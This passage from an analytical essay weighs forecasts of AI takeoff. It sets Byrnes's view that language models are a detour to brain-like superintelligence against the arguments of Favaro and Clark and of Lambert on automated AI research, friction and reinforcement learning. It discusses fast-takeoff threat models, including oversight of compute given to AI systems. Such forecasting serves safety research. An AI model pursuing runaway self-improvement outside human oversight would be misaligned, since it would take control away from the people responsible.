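The historical record includes one major change of design, the transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to it about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains in language modelling, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Extrapolating the average rate therefore already assumes that innovations of this size will occasionally appear. But the transformer and the LSTM both learned to predict human text. The algorithm Byrnes expects would learn in another way, so the size and timing of the earlier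 change are weak evidence about it.

The growth models also assume that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Byrnes expects them to get easier to find for a while after someone discovers the right algorithm. If he is right, a fast takeoff could occur even if feedback from language models had always been too weak to sustain acceleration. Language models might also take off without any new algorithm, contrary to his prediction, if their feedback did become strong enough.

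Burtsev's model allows for such a change. He treats the limit on progress as local to a research paradigm and shows that a breakthrough can move the limit outward and raise R at once. But his equations don't generate the breakthrough, so a modeller has to choose when it happens and how large it is, which are the two things that supporters and opponents of the detour view disagree about.

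## How holders and critics of the detour view read this evidence

Growth models take the arrival of a new algorithm as an input, so they can't show whether one is coming. People who have thought hard about that question read the evidence in three ways. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, at Anthropic, think AI has begun to drive its own development. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the gains are real but that friction will keep them from building into a takeoff. Byrnes thinks the gains are weak evidence about where superintelligence will come from.

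### Favaro and Clark on routine progress

Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, raise the main objection to their own case, which is that people still choose which problems to work on. If that choice matters most, Claude is a capable assistant that couldn't drive progress alone. They answer that most progress between rare breakthroughs is routine work, citing Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and they argue that AI is taking over the routine work.

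Favaro and Clark then suppose that Claude never acquires good research taste, and say that even this implies "compounding acceleration". People would spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that sets direction, and each person would steer far more work than before.

Amdahl's law suggests the compounding would eventually stop. Suppose setting direction takes 5% of the work and people do it no faster than before. If Claude does the other 95% ten times as fast, total output rises 6.9-fold, and at a hundred times as fast it rises 16.8-fold. Even if Claude worked instantly, output could rise only 20-fold. That would transform a laboratory, but a better Claude would then add nothing unless the human 5% also shrank. Favaro and Clark accept that the law applies to their own company, and they expect organisations to get better at finding and removing bottlenecks.

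They also suggest, more boldly, that models will acquire taste after lacking it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is a bit generous, because a reader can tell at once whether a model has understood a joke, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

They also describe a future close to the detour view, in which more compute and data don't produce good judgment and further progress needs a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. The replacement might still learn by imitation, so this is not quite what Byrnes expects. They think this future is unlikely because every ability they can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. That is a good reason to expect more progress on those abilities, but a weaker reason to expect good research taste, which they have measured only narrowly.

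### Lambert on friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter *Interconnects* in March 2026, Lambert accepts that models now help to improve themselves. But he argues that a runaway loop would require models to keep producing better models, with each generation bringing a bigger improvement than the last, without the process losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

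Lambert thinks one source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. When he was a doctoral student, people were very excited about AutoML, software that searches for good model designs automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon. The NanoGPT speedrun gives his view some support, since its maintainer would have accepted only about half of the agents' gains.

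Adding more agents also helps less and less, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a problem has ten promising approaches and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will cover six or seven and thirty will cover nine or ten, so the next thousand will add almost nothing. People also limit how many agents are useful. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but he doubts many people could come up with 300 tasks a day.

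In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, however, giving each agent a vague starting direction was largely enough to keep their ideas distinct, so this source of friction may be easier to remove than Lambert suggests.

He considers the last source minor. Company leaders decide who gets chips, and they are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of them for experiments that no person oversees.

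This reasoning rests on what Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because patents vary greatly in value and patent offices have changed their rules.

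Friction stops a feedback loop only if it is large enough. If each improvement would otherwise lead to another 1.5 times as large, friction must remove more than a third of each new improvement for the gains to die away. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size. A reader of *Interconnects* asked him whether the friction is fixed or just today's bottleneck, and his forecast depends on the answer. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before fits his prediction that 2026 would feel like a huge step. If the pace doubled twice more, his forecast of linear progress would be wrong.

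Lambert agrees with Byrnes on one important point. He thinks AI will make the industry very good at hill climbing, or improving an existing approach step by step. He worries that this won't bring the paradigm shifts, or changes in the basic approach to building AI, needed for new categories of AI. But he doesn't predict that a small group will find the next paradigm, or that superintelligence will quickly follow.

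### Byrnes on tools

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answers people who agree that superintelligence will need a new paradigm but expect language models to discover it. They think the shift would be one more step in a continuous process of AI doing AI research. He disagrees because he expects language models to remain research tools, like PyTorch, code editors and the online paper archive arXiv. When he polled his followers on X, most said language models help programming more than code editors do. He reported the result but kept both in the same category, so he apparently doesn't think greater usefulness alone makes language models more than research tools.

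In a 2026 discussion he gave a clearer criterion, saying that language models would not massively multiply the quantity or quality of the intellectual labour that goes into finding a new paradigm. This suggests testing whether a laboratory can get much more research done by running more copies of a model with the same staff. If it can, the model has become a form of labour, since a second good researcher may add nearly as much as the first, whereas a second copy of PyTorch adds nothing.

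By this test, the comparison with PyTorch already fails for some work. Nine copies of Claude did far better on the weak-to-strong problem than two researchers with a similar budget, after people had set up the problem and the scoring. The comparison holds up better for the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, where more copies would probably have produced more papers with the same faults. Inventing a new paradigm seems closer to these open questions, so Byrnes may be right about the case he cares about most.

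The comparison also leaves out feedback. Faster AI research does little to improve PyTorch, but it leads directly to better language models, which then speed up research again. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, even a tool with no autonomy could cause self-sustaining acceleration if each improvement to it contributed enough to research.

### If language models found the next paradigm

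Byrnes also writes that if language models did discover the new paradigm almost by themselves, contrary to his prediction, "I'm just not sure I even care." He considers the period before the shift a lesser problem, which most safety researchers already work on. He thinks the main danger comes afterwards, from AI that learns as brains do and needs very little compute.

This reply keeps the claim that the dangerous system won't itself be a language model, but gives up the idea that language models are a detour, because if they make the discovery, their progress largely determines when that system arrives. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a model would presumably have to surpass human researchers before it could invent a better paradigm. Language models would then have done what Byrnes says they never will, and would have been a step toward the dangerous system.

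The rest of Byrnes's scenario would change too. He expects people who work with toy models and publish openly to find the algorithm, in a world not very different from today's. If language models found it, the discovery would more likely happen at a company that could run huge numbers of them. Takeoff would then begin in a world that already had automated researchers. Byrnes thinks rules for large AI companies would help only slightly, but in this case they would matter much more.

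Byrnes accepts part of this. In 2026 he wrote that whether humans or language models invent the new paradigm affects its timing but doesn't matter much for the technical problem of making it safe. He also told a commenter who imagined a billion automated AI researchers that the two of them disagreed less than it seemed if those researchers were going to invent a new paradigm. This is a reasonable way for someone who works on the safety of brain-like AI to set priorities, but it isn't a defense of his forecast about language models.

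### Objections about reinforcement learning

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asked whether reinforcement learning could teach a strong language model to solve problems that no person can. A proof checker, the economy or nature can reward a correct answer that nobody knew in advance. Byrnes replied that he had brought up imitation to explain why language models became useful so early, not to show that they would stall. He offered a weaker wording, that up to 2024 their power came almost entirely from imitation, though he still believed the stronger one.

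A commenter also objected that reinforcement learning might find the "core of intelligence" by chance. The commenter argued that long chains of reasoning let a model combine simple algorithms into more advanced ones, that training keeps the combinations that work, and that evolution found the brain by brute force. Byrnes answered that every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the earliest perceptron to the Transformer, came from deliberate research, and that blind search at most set a few details. The commenter replied that no earlier search method had been as powerful as reinforcement learning on language models, and that this kind of discovery might need to happen only once.

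AlphaEvolve blurs Byrnes's distinction, because a language model proposes informed changes and an automatic search decides which to keep. Using this method to find a new learning algorithm would require a useful score for unfinished versions. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. If he is right, a search that favours whatever works best today would discard it.

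But he expects training to take only a couple of weeks on something like ten data-centre GPUs. A company with 100,000 such chips could then test 10,000 candidates every two weeks. If early versions gave even a faint sign of promise, this low compute requirement would make the algorithm much easier for language models to find.

Two commenters disagreed about whether there would be such a sign. One argued that evolution works by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. The other pointed out that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, you may have nothing that runs until you add the last piece.

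Byrnes returned to the subject in 2026 with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, arguing that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning puts far less information into a model than an hour spent on imitation. A reader asked why companies would then spend a fifth or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that the change to the model is small but greatly improves the abilities companies want, and that they know of no cheaper way to get that improvement in the best models.

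Another reader pointed out that some information matters far more than the rest. A working reinforcement learning program fits into 500 lines of code, while a model stores vast amounts of trivia, so a small change could still transform how it reasons. Byrnes largely agreed, so his claim is mainly about where a model's knowledge comes from and doesn't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

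Byrnes has a better argument from the results. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. A teenager who studies number theory for years ends up with notes that her younger self couldn't follow. By contrast, language models' reasoning is still fairly easy to read after reinforcement learning. Mathematicians can also understand recent AI results, such as the one on the unit distance conjecture, using concepts they already knew or can find in textbooks. He concludes that reinforcement learning has so far adjusted what models took from human writing but has not built a comparable body of new knowledge.

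One reader objected that legible text is poor evidence of what goes on inside a model. Mathematicians often reach an insight before they can put it into words, and then write it up in standard terms. Others thought AlphaZero was a misleading standard, because a program can easily play Go against itself and always learns who won.

### What has changed since 2025

In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted having written that language models would "plateau", but he kept his forecast. He explained that chess programs improve every year and still aren't going to take over the world. Language models, in his view, may likewise keep getting better at some things and always lack others that matter more. He still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever".

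This version is harder to refute, because it allows language models to improve without limit on many tasks. Byrnes admits he finds it tricky to turn the missing ability into predictions about what future models will and won't do. He also says he has never published his full case against language models becoming superintelligent and doesn't plan to. Critics can therefore test some of his predictions but not the reasoning behind them.

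The essay changed at least one reader's mind. This reader wrote that the constant discussion of language models had made them stop thinking about other kinds of AI, and that even MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, now seemed to think that language models might lead to human-level AI. The evidence on AI-assisted research matters more for Yudkowsky's older view than for Byrnes's. Yudkowsky thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that AI would become much better at AI research and improve itself rapidly, whereas the takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't depend on self-improvement.

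### How much each observation counts

An observation counts against a view only if it was less likely on that view than on the alternatives. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the view is true) / P(observation if it is false).

One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the sudden-takeoff view predicted almost nothing about investment in earlier AI systems, while the gradual view predicted a lot of it. The critic counted the massive investment that followed as evidence of about 2 to 1 against a sudden takeoff. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50% probability of sudden takeoff to 33%, but a 90% probability only to 82%.

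The same method applies to Byrnes's claim that language models are only research tools. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method, and readers can substitute their own.

| Observation | Probability if models are only tools | Probability if they are becoming more | A 50% belief in the tool claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% saving in training time | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Models write 80% of a laboratory's code | 50% | 80% | 38% |
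| Models originate a change of paradigm | 2% | 30% | 6% |

The 1% saving changes almost nothing, since engineers had long used automatic searches to speed up the same kind of code.

The share of AI-written code is harder to judge. Byrnes never said that language models couldn't write most of a laboratory's software. But people who expected them to become researchers also expected them to become good programmers first, so it fits their view better. Someone who predicted in 2025 that models would stall well before this point should use a lower figure than 50%. If they gave this share of AI-written code a 20% chance, their belief in the detour view should fall from 50% to 20%. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is largely the same development, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

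If language models originated a change of paradigm, that would be strong evidence against the tool claim, because Byrnes expects that they won't. To count as originating it, the models would have to recognise the idea's promise and pursue it. If a person picked the idea out of thousands of the models' suggestions, the credit would be shared and the evidence weaker.

Even then, his claim that takeoff will come from a different algorithm could be true. That claim would be weakened too if the models found a replacement for the Transformer that still learned from human text, and that system took off.

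### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about learning without a verifier. Byrnes gives the example of an AI running a restaurant. He says people who work on language models would collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning, neither of which a human owner has ever needed. One critic replied that the method makes no difference if AI systems can do this preparation themselves, quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that it would then matter little for the speed of takeoff, but said the preparation is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist. A good test would be to give models unfamiliar jobs that last for months, with no special training beforehand, and see whether they improve as they work.

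They also disagree about research taste. Favaro and Clark think models may acquire it the way they acquired other abilities, while Lambert expects the intuition of a few top researchers to remain a bottleneck. Byrnes thinks AI will become excellent at AI research only through a general competence that extends to every other field. Outsiders can test this claim. It would be false if a language model became as good as the best researchers at choosing AI experiments but still couldn't run a small company.

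Finally, holders and critics disagree about whether a much more efficient learning algorithm is within reach. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader noted that several alternatives to the Transformer match its performance but don't substantially exceed it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the approach these designs share might limit them all.

A third reader calculated how much memory a brain-like system would need. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, or the memory of more than 3,000 top gaming GPUs. Even with a hundredth as many connections and two bits for each, the system would need 250 gigabytes, about eight times what one card holds. These figures are a serious problem for Byrnes's estimate that a single gaming GPU would be enough, unless an artificial system can work with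 far fewer parameters than the brain has connections.

The critic who weighed the evidence from investment put the chance of something close to Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In the version the critic assessed, a small team with fewer than 32 top-end GPUs goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. But experiments on this scale are becoming affordable. According to one comment from 2025, roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 then and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, the computation at the upper end of Byrnes's training estimate would cost about $13,000.
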